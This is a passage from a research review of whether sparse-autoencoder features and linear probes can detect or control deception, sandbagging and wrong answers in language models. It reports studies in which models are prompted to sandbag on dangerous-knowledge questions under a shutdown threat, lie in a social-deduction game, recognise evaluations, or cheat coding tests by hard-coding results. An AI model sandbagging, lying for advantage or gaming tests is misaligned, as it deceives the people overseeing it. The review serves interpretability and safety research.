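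The replies suggest a third explanation, which the controls do not address, that the features may represent the topic of pretence. With the features amplified, the model wrote that it was "simply simulating responses" and that its words were "a fabrication of awareness". Amplifying a feature for pretence would make the model talk about pretence, and a model that describes itself as pretending will deny being conscious. Suppressing the feature would remove the words the model usually uses for that denial. On this reading, the steering changes what the model talks about without affecting its willingness to deceive.

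The label "concealing artificial nature" also fits badly with the honesty account. Amplifying a feature that makes a model conceal that it is artificial should produce fewer statements that it is a machine. Yet replies under joint amplification contain many such statements, and amplifying this feature alone reduced claims of consciousness to zero or nearly zero. Either the label is wrong or the feature responds to any discussion of what an AI is, regardless of the position expressed.

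### Critics and the researchers' answers

One published critique focuses on the prompt, whose instruction to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations" leaves little room for anything but a first-person description. The critic gave Gemini 3.0 Pro a similar prompt about running, and it described burning lungs and sweat in its eyes, which nobody would take as a report of actual exercise. The example supports the point about the prompt, but the prompt cannot explain why suppression and amplification had opposite effects, because it was the same in all the steering runs. To explain that difference, the critic proposes that the features keep the model in its trained role as an assistant, but offers no test of this.

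Others accept the result but question what it means. *The State of AI Consciousness Research*, a survey that grew out of a talk by Berg, concludes that the experiment rules out the model merely telling users what they want to hear. The survey leaves open the possibility that suppressing the features brings out a habit of claiming consciousness that the model absorbed from human writing. The essay *The New AI Consciousness Paper* raises the same doubt about what appears to be this experiment, which it describes as a "lie detector" test. That description goes too far, because the experiment steered the features, and its reported results do not show whether they were active when the unsteered model denied being conscious. They should have been active if the denial was a lie and the features detect lies.

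Berg and colleagues answered some of these objections in advance. They point out that the prompt asking for ideas about consciousness produced almost no claims of experience in most models, so bringing up the subject is not enough to produce them. They also acknowledge that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case features for role-play would not reveal the imitation.

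Later work by Berg, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, still forthcoming when the survey described it, adds a comparison that the first experiment lacked. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B talked freely while the researchers amplified features for sincerity. The conversation drifted into mutual declarations of consciousness, as conversations between copies of Claude often do. Amplifying features for agreeableness or sycophancy did not have this effect. The result therefore depends on the type of feature, but a feature for sincere-sounding talk could produce it as easily as one for honesty.

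### Pretending not to know

A small test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) shows how much a comparison with unrelated features matters. The post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* tested Llama 3.3 70B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model normally got 58.6% right. It got 15.6% right when a prompt warned that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent and told it to get as many answers wrong as possible.

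The researchers then steered 15 features from the Goodfire SAE, one at a time, to see whether the missing ability would return. Five had labels related to sandbagging, deception or testing, five concerned expertise and accuracy, and five were unrelated. The unrelated ones were hand-picked, so they are not a random sample. The measure was the share of lost accuracy that came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6\%}{58.6\% - 15.6\%}$$

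| Intervention | Best recovery | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing "Random selection probability word problems" | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| Suppressing "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage" | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Amplifying "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions (kaomoji)" | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Telling the model that this is not an evaluation | 83.3% | 51.4% |

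The second label almost defines sandbagging, and suppressing that feature helped. But suppressing an unrelated feature helped slightly more, and suppressing a feature for Japanese emoticons helped nearly as much. The post describes the results as mixed, with the relevant features slightly better than the unrelated ones overall.

The accuracy column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that steering with the three features may have disrupted the model's sandbagging without restoring much of its ability to answer correctly. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The prompted model scored below that, which means it often identified the right answer and avoided it. Steering that only disrupted this avoidance would bring accuracy back to 25%, a recovery of about 22%. All three features ended up close to this figure, while a short addition to the prompt recovered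 far more.

The 24.7% recovery from a feature for misrepresenting one's ability would have looked like a success without the comparison to unrelated features. The consciousness experiment used the same model and SAE but reported no such comparison.

### How these results can all be right

Berg and colleagues changed the model's answers with deception features, but DeLeeuw and colleagues could not. Both studies used Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, and at least one feature label, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", appears in both. The studies differ in several other ways.

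| Study | What counted as deceptive | How the features were chosen | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | A wrong answer given on instruction | Largest change between prompts | None |
| Concealment analysis | A finished reply that hides an objective | Significant difference between replies | None |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues | A false claim that helps win a game | Search of the labels | −1 to +1 |
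| Berg and colleagues | Possibly, a denial of consciousness | Labels on deception and role-play | −0.6 to +0.6, singly and jointly |
| Sandbagging post | A wrong answer given on instruction | By hand, from the labels | −1 to +1 |

The effect of steering depends as much on how often the model already shows a behaviour as on how strongly it is steered. Llama claimed to be conscious in about 3 runs out of 10 without steering, so moderate steering could change many of its answers. Suppressing the "tactical deception" feature alone raised this to 7 out of 10, which multiplies the odds by about five. If Llama lied in 99% of games, reducing those odds by the same factor would still leave it lying in about 95%, and a handful of trials would show no change. This is only a rough illustration, because DeLeeuw and colleagues steered somewhat more strongly, but it shows that a feature could change the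 odds equally in both experiments and seem to work in only one.

The effect of amplifying a feature doesn't show what suppressing it would do. Templeton and colleagues got Claude 3 Sonnet to plan a lie by strongly amplifying a feature for secrecy. But a feature that can start a lie need not be part of every lie, so suppressing this one might not prevent a lie that the model produces by another route.

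Researchers also disagree about what deception is. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes between inventing false content, leaving out relevant truths and framing accurate claims misleadingly. It also separates strategic deception, which serves a goal, from behaviour that misleads without one. Under this scheme, an invented citation can count as deceptive behaviour even if the model has no goal in giving it. DeLeeuw and colleagues likewise define deception without reference to what the model believes, although in their game the prompt specifies the model's role. A feature that tracks false content could detect deception well under a definition like this but poorly under one that requires the speaker to know the content is false.

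Which features are active could also depend on whether the model treats the situation as real. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports evidence from linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B that models may recognise many of the prompts in existing deception tests as evaluations. A model that treats a prompt as a test or a game may make a false statement as part of playing a role, so its features for role-play might be active while any features for lying are not.

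The best explanation of these results is that the features track the topic of deception or pretence, along with the wording that goes with it. This would explain why they were inactive during plain lies, why they respond to instructions that mention dishonesty, and why amplifying them makes a model describe itself as a simulation. It is less clear why suppressing them would raise TruthfulQA scores, if it does. The dictionaries may still contain a feature for lying itself, perhaps under a label that nobody would think to search for.

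### Lie detectors trained with labels

A supervised lie detector does not require a search for labels, because its training data specify which answers are false. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) applied this method to the same question as Berg and colleagues, using Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

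They trained their classifiers on questions with known answers, such as "Is it true that humans can get bruises?", and kept only those that the model could answer. They then asked each question twice more, once with an instruction always to say "Yes" and once with an instruction always to say "No", but kept the true answer as the label. A classifier that only predicted the model's next word would fail on many of these examples, so this design removes the ambiguity in Long and colleagues' probes. On questions held back from training, logistic regression was almost perfectly accurate, and two other linear methods reached about 90%.

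Kaiser and Enderby then asked about 50 questions on consciousness, each in an affirmative and a negated form. The models consistently attributed consciousness to humans and denied being conscious themselves. The classifiers gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful. Larger Qwen models made these denials more confidently than smaller ones.

The negated questions matter because a model that tends to say "yes" would contradict itself on them. The two sets of results can both hold, although Kaiser and Enderby present theirs as a contrast with the earlier work. Their models answered direct questions without the focusing prompt, and Berg and colleagues also got no claims from Llama in that condition, even with the features suppressed. Kaiser and Enderby suggest combining the methods. For instance, researchers could run their classifiers on Llama 3.3 70B after the focusing prompt,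 with and without the features suppressed, to see whether its claims and denials register as true.

The classifiers also have a weakness on this subject, because their accuracy is known only for questions with agreed answers. A classifier that had learned to recognise what people commonly say would be accurate on questions about bruises, but it would probably classify "language models are not conscious" as true, since that is the claim made by the model's developers and in most of its training text.

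Probes can also miss lies told for a purpose. Those of Ying and colleagues could barely detect lies told to agree with a user unless their training data included such lies. Kaiser and Enderby's training lies are all "Yes" and "No" answers that the model was instructed to give. Testing their classifiers on the hidden Fascist in *The Secret Agenda* would show whether they also work when the model has something to gain by lying.

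## Features that predict the model's own wrong answers

Kaiser and Enderby trained their lie detectors only on questions that the model could answer. Many wrong answers are honest mistakes, which the model may not represent as false. The model's activations can still predict these mistakes, because models do worse on some kinds of question than on others.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 history questions correctly but only 40 of 100 physics questions. A feature that is active on every physics question and no history question is active on 60 of the 70 wrong answers (86%) and 40 of the 130 right ones (31%). It detects wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77, although it represents only the subject. Other properties of a question can have the same effect.

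| What the feature tracks | Why it goes with errors | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A model that hesitates between answers is wrong more often | Compare right and wrong answers given with equal confidence |
| Topic or difficulty | The model is weaker on some material | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
| Answer format | The model copes badly with one layout | Ask the same question in another layout |
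| Option position | A model that favours A is wrong more often when the answer is D | Reorder the options |

Problem difficulty alone can account for much of a detector's success at predicting wrong answers. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, without an SAE, to predict whether a model's written solution to a mathematics problem ends in a wrong answer. On Qwen2.5 3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95 across new problems. The researchers then had the model attempt the same problems five times each and compared right and wrong attempts within each problem. The difference in probe scores was $d = 0.55$, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed. This figure is rough because only 18 problems had both right and wrong attempts, but it suggests that much of the probe's success comes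 from recognising hard problems.

### Crossing correctness with confidence

To separate error from uncertainty, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B about 14,000 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities $p_i$ that the model gives to the four answer letters:

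$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one letter and 1.39 when the four letters are equally likely. The researchers labeled the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest "uncertain", and left out the middle half. They searched every layer for SAE features that were more active on one group of answers than on confident right answers. They then ablated the top features of each kind at the last token of the prompt.

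| Group of features | More active on | Found in Llama | Found in Gemma | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Uncertain right answers | 700 | 7,766 | Some single features cost up to 10.2 points of accuracy in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma |
| Incorrectness | Confident wrong answers | 255 | 3,778 | Almost none on average |
| Mixed | Both | 102 | 934 | A screened set added 1.1 points in Llama and 0.2 in Gemma |

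Only some of the uncertainty features that Patel and colleagues call "functionally essential" fit that description. Of the 160 they tested in Llama, 63 caused no loss of accuracy when ablated one at a time, and ablating all 63 together barely changed it. Accuracy fell most when they ablated features in the last few layers, where a feature can affect the answer letter almost directly.

Ablating an incorrectness feature changed Llama's accuracy by an average of −0.03 points. The effect may be this small because the features have little to do with errors, rather than because they track errors without influencing the model's answers. A classifier that used the activity of these features predicted errors little better than guessing. The group is also the least stable of the three. When the researchers divided confident from uncertain answers at the median instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness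 features stayed in the group, compared with 90% of the mixed ones. Some features may also have qualified by chance, because the researchers tested thousands without correcting for the number of tests.

The researchers used half of the questions to find mixed features that, when ablated, lowered entropy without reducing accuracy. In Llama, ablating the 55 features that passed this screen raised accuracy on the other half from 61.9% to 63.0%. Ablating random features that passed the same screen gave 62.0%. In Gemma, accuracy rose by 0.2 points, or about 14 more right answers out of 7,021.

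Llama's average entropy fell much further, from 0.82 to 0.21, which Patel and colleagues count in favour of the edit. Lower entropy is an improvement only if the model has become correspondingly more reliable. If the top letter had the same probability on every question and the other three shared the rest equally, these entropies would correspond to probabilities of about 75% and 96% for the chosen answer. By that rough measure, the edit made the model far more confident while its accuracy rose by one point.

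### What abstaining gains and costs

The mixed features were more useful as detectors. A logistic regression on only three of them, all from layer 18 of Llama's 32, predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.787. The entropy of the model's own output did slightly better, at 0.805, but the three features are available earlier, about halfway through the computation.

Patel and colleagues used this classifier to decide when the model should abstain. When the model answered only if the classifier gave at least a 60% chance of being right, it answered 53% of the questions (its coverage), and accuracy on the answered questions rose from 62% to 81%. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

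| | Questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 7,021 | 4,347 | 2,674 | 62% |
| Answered | 3,709 | 3,015 | 694 | 81% |
| Withheld | 3,312 | 1,332 | 1,980 | 40% |

Abstaining prevented 1,980 wrong answers but also withheld 1,332 right ones. Abstaining is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. Accuracy rises only because the remaining questions are easier for the model.

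When the researchers instead offered "I don't know" as a fifth option, Llama chose it only 619 times and reached 64%. This is a weaker baseline than output entropy, whose higher AUROC suggests that entropy-based abstention would work about as well as feature-based abstention.

### Screening features for shortcuts

All the questions in that study have four lettered options, so a feature could predict errors by tracking the letters or the layout. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested for such shortcuts in Gemma 3 1B and 4B. Their eight datasets cover common sense, science, medicine, popular misconceptions and fact-checking. They presented each question in three layouts and several option orders, for about 1.5 million prompts in total.

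They recorded SAE features at six positions and trained a classifier at each one to separate wrong answers from right ones.

| Position | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question | 0.57 |
| All the options | 0.66 |
| Text of the strongest wrong option | 0.69 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.72 |
| Reasoning written by the model | 0.74 |
| Text of the correct option | 0.75 |

The detectors on the correct option and the strongest wrong option are unusable in practice, because finding those options requires the answer key. The reasoning figure also includes cases where the model explained its answer after giving it. The low score for the question suggests that its topic and apparent difficulty explain few of the errors within each dataset. Most of the signal appears after the model has read the options.

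The researchers next gave every feature four artifact scores, each for a different shortcut.

| Score | High when the feature's activity |
|---|---|
| Option letter | Depends on which letter is correct |
| Prompt | Changes with the layout |
| Permutation | Changes when the options are in a different order |
| Text | Follows the question's category, length or wording |

They converted each score to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting, and took the highest of the four as the feature's artifact risk:

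$$a = \max(q_{\text{letter}}, q_{\text{prompt}}, q_{\text{permutation}}, q_{\text{text}})$$

A feature with percentiles of 0.40, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.30 has a risk of 0.90, the highest of the four, and fails because the limit is 0.80. Because the limit applies to percentiles, a fifth of the features exceed it on each score, so between 20% and 80% of all features must fail in any one setting, however clean or contaminated they are.

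The screen could also discard real error features. If a model answers a question correctly in one option order and wrongly in another, a feature that tracks the mistake would change with the order and so get a high permutation score. If the model favours the letter A, a true error feature would also depend on which letter is correct. Features that pass the screen are therefore less likely to be shortcuts, but they are not necessarily the best candidates for an error signal.

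Of 81,304 features with some predictive value at the positions that need no answer key, 2,205 passed this screen and several others, such as a minimum number of active prompts. The researchers kept the 300 most predictive. For each of these they computed the direct logit attribution, which estimates how far a feature pushes the output towards the correct letter:

$$C_i = f_i(x)\, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

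Here $u$ is the vector that the model uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for a letter, and "wrong" means the strongest wrong letter. The attribution covers only the feature's direct path to the output, not its effects through later layers. Choosing features with large or consistent attributions left 55, of which 26 were still flagged as possibly tracking an artifact or a topic.

### Changing the 55 features

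Nourbakhsh and colleagues then edited the features one at a time, on up to ten test prompts per setting where the feature was most active. They set it to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they made the same edits to randomly chosen active features. They measured the change in the margin, which compares the probabilities of the correct letter and the strongest wrong one:

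$$m = \ln \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

| Tokens edited | Features | Edits | Average size of margin shift | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question or options | Selected | 41,280 | 0.187 | 35 | 36 |
| Question or options | Random | 28,545 | 0.146 | 8 | 13 |
| Last token | Selected | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Last token | Random | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |

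Editing the selected features at the question and the options moved the margin more than editing random ones. It also corrected a larger share of wrong answers, 0.19% against 0.06%, and both differences are larger than the estimated uncertainty. But the edits to the selected features introduced as many errors as they corrected. Each feature was edited in five ways on each prompt, so the 35 corrections come from only 14 of the 8,256 combinations of feature and prompt. After adjusting for edit size, the difference in margin shift was clear only at the options. At the last token, editing the selected features moved the margin less than editing random ones.

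Flips are rare partly because the models often give their wrong answers high probability. The 1B model got 56% of the test prompts wrong, and on 52% it gave a wrong letter a probability of at least 0.7. The correct letter then has at most 0.3, so the margin is −0.85 or lower, and an average shift of 0.19 is far too small to reverse it.

The selected features were also no more consistent than random ones in pushing the same question in the same direction across layouts and option orders. A feature that favoured the correct option in one layout could favour a wrong one in another. The margin shifted steadily further with stronger edits in only 52% of cases, compared with 47% for random features. If a feature meant "this answer is wrong", reformatting the question should not reverse its effect. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that these features reflect competition between the options in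 a particular prompt, not a general mechanism behind wrong answers.

### HalluSAE

A stronger claim about errors comes from Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, who describe 100 features in Gemma 2 9B as "mechanistically responsible" for moving its outputs away from the facts. Their method has three steps. First, it measures how far the feature strengths at each layer lie from their average on factual answers, $\mu$:

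$$E = \lVert f(x) - \mu \rVert^2$$

Chen, Fan and colleagues call this distance potential energy, by analogy with physics. The gap between hallucinated and factual answers grew most sharply from layer 23 to layer 35, so the method searches those layers. It ranks features by their direct logit attribution towards the wrong answer, keeps the top 100, and trains a logistic regression on their strengths.

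The HalluSAE detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on HaluEval, a benchmark of factual and hallucinated answers, and 0.80 on trivia questions from a dataset it was not trained on. The best rival method scored 0.84 and 0.79, so HalluSAE's lead shrank from 0.09 on HaluEval to 0.01 on the new dataset.

The features the paper highlights could represent the content of particular wrong answers. One was most active when the model wrongly answered with the year 1993, and another when it confused pairs such as Tesla and Edison. A feature for the year 1993 would behave like the first on a dataset where 1993 is usually the wrong answer, but it would also be active when 1993 is right. The paper bases its causal claim on attribution and prediction, and its experiments do not test whether changing the features changes the answers.

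Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE to their multiple-choice questions. The adapted detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.775, but classifiers built on 100 random active features reached 0.761, so the method's choice of features mattered little. Of the 711 features that the detectors used, 679 (95.5%) failed the artifact test in every setting where the method had selected them, well above the 80% that can fail in a single setting by construction.

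Editing these features at the last token strongly shifted the model's preferences, moving the margin by an average of 1.76, over seven times as much as editing random features. But it corrected only 0.33% of wrong answers, compared with 0.35% for random features.

Part of this failure may come from the adaptation. The original attribution compares words such as "Tesla" and "Edison", but in a multiple-choice test it compares letters, so it will favour features that promote particular letters, which the artifact test penalises. The chosen features were also typically active on 58% of prompts, compared with 0.13% for the 55 selected features, which could explain some of the difference in margin shifts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also used smaller models and two fixed layers instead of HalluSAE's layer search. Their results show that a good detection score does not establish the causal claim,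 but they do not directly test the original 100 features.

### SAE features against linear probes

An SAE detector also has to be compared with a linear probe trained on the same activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison, using 113 labelled datasets and mainly Gemma 2 9B. One dataset labels answers to science questions as correct or incorrect, and others cover grammar, emotions, news headlines and many other topics. For each dataset, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five standard classifiers trained directly on the residual stream.

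For each dataset, the researchers picked the classifier that did best on separate validation data, once with the SAE classifiers among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on the test data. This imitates someone who has to choose a method in advance, and avoids the bias of comparing the best test results of each kind, which would favour whichever kind had more entries. Including the SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average AUROC. The SAE classifiers did not help when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some of the labels were wrong, although a dictionary of ready-made concepts might be expected to help under these conditions.

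SAE classifiers did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. The feature activated on the English words but not on the French ones. A falsehood feature chosen using English trivia could fail in the same way.

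Studies that favour SAEs often combine a feature's activity across all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this on 60 datasets, using each feature's highest activity at any token, the share of datasets where the SAE classifier beat its rivals rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the rival classifiers still used only the last token. When the researchers added a rival method that learns which tokens to use, the SAE's share fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions that combining activity across tokens does not explain every disagreement, because the studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines.

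Newer comparisons have not reversed the result. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), classifiers on SAE features and linear probes on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B tied at 92.21% accuracy. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beats other SAEs on one standard benchmark but only marginally on the 113 datasets. Linear probes usually do better on narrower tasks. They led on unanswerable questions in the study by Heindrich and colleagues, and on unfamiliar names in Qwen3.6-27B, though in the latter case by less than the margin of error.

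In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 11 models to separate correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97, while individual SAE features explained less than 6% of the variance. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another scored between 0.39 and 0.66, which is close to guessing. Training on several datasets together raised this to 0.73–0.91 in chat models with at least a billion parameters.

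Comparing scores from different papers directly is risky because the models and set-ups differ. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 for probes on HaluEval questions, compared with 0.93 for HalluSAE on the same benchmark. A score so close to perfect may mean that the hallucinated answers are recognisable from how they are written. The same kind of probe reached 0.90–0.93 on TruthfulQA.

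The SAEs' weaker results may be partly because the models do not store these concepts as single directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removed that possibility by training SAEs on artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features, each with its own direction. The SAEs still detected the true features poorly, so at least some of the problem lies in how SAEs learn their dictionaries.

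### What an SAE adds when a probe is more accurate

An SAE classifier is easier to inspect than a probe, because each of its inputs is a feature with example texts and usually a label. Kantamneni and colleagues used this to find faults in their datasets. A single feature separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in one. Another feature, for ungrammatical text, flagged many sentences that a well-known grammar benchmark had wrongly labelled as grammatical. By a majority vote of three language models, 25% of the benchmark's labels were wrong.

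Ordinary probes can make both discoveries without an SAE. One probe, run over a large body of text, was also most active on punctuation, and another flagged much the same mislabelled sentences. The SAE is partly useful because public sites already hold examples and labels for its features. It also splits a detector into parts, so a researcher can remove one suspicious feature and keep the rest. In two of three datasets where the SAE classifier had transferred badly, dropping the features that a language model judged irrelevant improved the AUROC on the new data by 0.02 and 0.05. In the third, it made the result worse.

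These benefits depend on interpreting the features correctly. The best feature for detecting places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was about the names of researchers. A plausible label can be just as misleading, as Ma and colleagues showed for reasoning features using token-injection tests. For error detection, it makes sense to use a linear probe to flag possible errors and SAE features to investigate what might have triggered the probe.

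An imperfect error detector could still be useful for software, because a developer can run the code and check. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an SAE direction that flagged incorrect programs with an F1 score of 0.82. How good that score is depends on how often the model fails. If 70% of its programs were wrong, flagging every program would give the same score. The direction still worked after the model was trained as an assistant, and the paper suggests using it to tell developers which code to review. Using SAE directions to correct the code was less successful. Constant steering had a repair rate of 4% and a corruption rate of 15%, so the paper recommends steering only when the detector predicts an error.

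## Why a feature can signal falsehood without controlling the answer

The direction that was good at flagging faulty programs repaired very few of them. One possible reason is that a model can carry information about truth that its later layers barely use when choosing the next word. Another is that researchers often pick the wrong features to change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026) tests both ideas by breaking an accurate truth probe into SAE features and removing them in groups.

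### Scoring each feature twice

The probe is the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, fitted at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct. As in the experiment by Long and colleagues, the model is instructed to answer incorrectly when it judges simple statements. The researchers record the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes "True" or "False". Even with this instruction, the probe separates true from false statements at that token with an AUROC of 0.98.

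An SAE with 16,384 features then rebuilds each residual stream vector $x$. Leaving aside a constant and the reconstruction error, the score of a probe with weights $w$ is a sum over features:

$$w \cdot x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

The alignment score of a feature, $c_i = w \cdot d_i$, measures how much one unit of the feature changes the probe's output. The researchers rank all features by the absolute value of this score.

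A second score concerns the model's answer. Let $M$ be the margin, meaning the model's raw score for "True" minus its raw score for "False". The gradient score is

$$A_i = \text{average of } \left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|$$

taken over the statements. It estimates how far the margin would move if the feature became slightly stronger or weaker.

The two rankings have little in common. They share 12 of their top 100 features, while chance would give fewer than one, and the overlap stays between 11% and 14% for cutoffs from the top 16 to the top 200. Across the dictionary, the rank correlation is 0.10.

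The researchers form three sets of equal size from the rankings. The shared set contains features near the top of both rankings. The probe-only set contains the best-aligned features that are not near the top of the gradient ranking, and the random set comes from the remaining features. They ablate one set at a time and count a flip when the margin changes sign. They also check coherence, the share of outputs that are still "True" or "False", because flips would mean little if the model had broken down. Coherence stayed at 100% for all three sets.

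### A worked example

Neither score depends on how active a feature usually is. The invented numbers below show why this matters. Suppose three features make up the probe's whole score of 1.0, and the margin is also 1.0, so the model answers "True".

| Feature | Alignment | Gradient | Strength | Adds to the probe's score | Adds to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
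| B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 30 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| C | −0.4 | 0 | 5 | −2.0 | 0 |

Feature A comes first in both rankings, but it is inactive on this statement, so ablating it changes nothing. Feature B has the weakest alignment of the three, but ablating it lowers the probe's score to −2.0 and the margin to −0.5, so the probe now classifies the statement as false and the model now answers "False". Ablating Feature C raises the probe's score to 3.0 but does not change the model's answer.

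The paper suggests that the shared set has strong effects because it keeps only features that are both active and aligned. The definitions don't guarantee this, since feature A would qualify for the shared set without ever being active.

### Which features flipped the answer

In the main comparison, ablating shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. Reaching 27% took 54 shared features, and ablating 16 flipped 13%. The gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, where shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The flip rate for shared features peaked at 31% with 96 ablated and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

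The next table compares more ways of choosing 16 features, averaged over five runs, with the effect of removing the whole truth direction.

| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% | – |
| Features chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best-aligned features | 6.1% | 0.16 |
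| Features with the highest gradient scores | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The researchers chose features by both alignment and activity. They trained a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature so that the weighted contributions reproduced the probe's score from as few features as possible. This selected 16 features, only three of which were among the 16 best-aligned. Removing the 16 selected features flipped almost as many answers as removing the entire direction.

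This result softens the claim in the paper's title. The truth direction does affect the answer, and so do the features that make up most of the probe's score. The features that have little effect are those whose directions merely point the same way as the probe's. Inactivity alone can't explain their weak effect, because removing the best-aligned features took away 13.9% of the residual stream vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared set.

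The shared set is harder to explain because removing it changed the probe's score by only 5% but flipped two-thirds as many answers as removing the whole direction. According to the paper, these features carry the truth signal that the probe measures. If so, removing them should have changed the score much more, unless their contributions cancel each other out. They may instead affect the answer along directions the probe does not use, for example by promoting the word "True".

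Feature lists of this kind also depend on how the probe was trained, so two similarly accurate probes can give very different lists of "truth features". The researchers trained logistic regression probes on the same data with penalties of different strengths, and every probe was at least 98% accurate in training. But of the features in the top 30 for either the least or the most heavily penalised probe, only 7% were in both lists.

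### Changed answers without restored honesty

On 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, which implies that 74 right answers became wrong and 16 wrong answers became right. The model had instructions to answer incorrectly, so most of the flips brought its answers into line with those instructions.

The paper treats the one-sided flips as a sign that the features are causal, but the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation. If the ablation flipped answers regardless of what they were, about 80 of the 90 flips would still go from "True" to "False". The average margin is better evidence of a consistent effect in one direction, since it fell from 2.28 to 0.10 as the researchers ablated up to 96 shared features.

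A model that answers "True" nine times out of ten is also a poor example of lying, because it seems to be following a habit at least as much as the instruction to lie. All the tests used this instruction, so they cannot show whether the same features affect the model's honest answers. The effect also varied by subject. In a test with equal numbers of statements from each subject, the ablation flipped 24% of answers about Spanish words and none of those about animal classes.

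An appendix applies the method to a second probe, on Qwen3 8B, which detects programs that cheat by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's margin, and the rest was in the reconstruction error. Ablating the most relevant features changed about a third of the probe's verdicts on the reconstructed vectors but less than 5% on the original vectors. A researcher who tested only the reconstructed vectors would have wrongly concluded that the SAE had captured the signal.

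### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues offer a more general reason why a feature that detects something well may be poor at controlling the answer. They gave 100 random features at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B an input score, for responding to particular words, and an output score, for making the model write those words. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and few features scored high on both.

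One input feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". An output feature at layer 22 made the model more likely to write "hair". Steering with it turned a sentence about a woman in the distance into a fluent one about a girl whose hair was a mess.

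A truth feature may fit neither role. In the middle layers, where the Gemma truth probe works well, most features score low on both. Such features may act through other features in later layers. Both scores would miss this indirect effect, because they start from the tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes.

An informal Anthropic study from May 2026 followed these later connections, using features from a cross-layer transcoder. Two features were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Similar texts activated them most strongly, and both promoted words for "green". Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for colour codes. On a question about the code for green, inhibiting it changed the answer to the code for blue.

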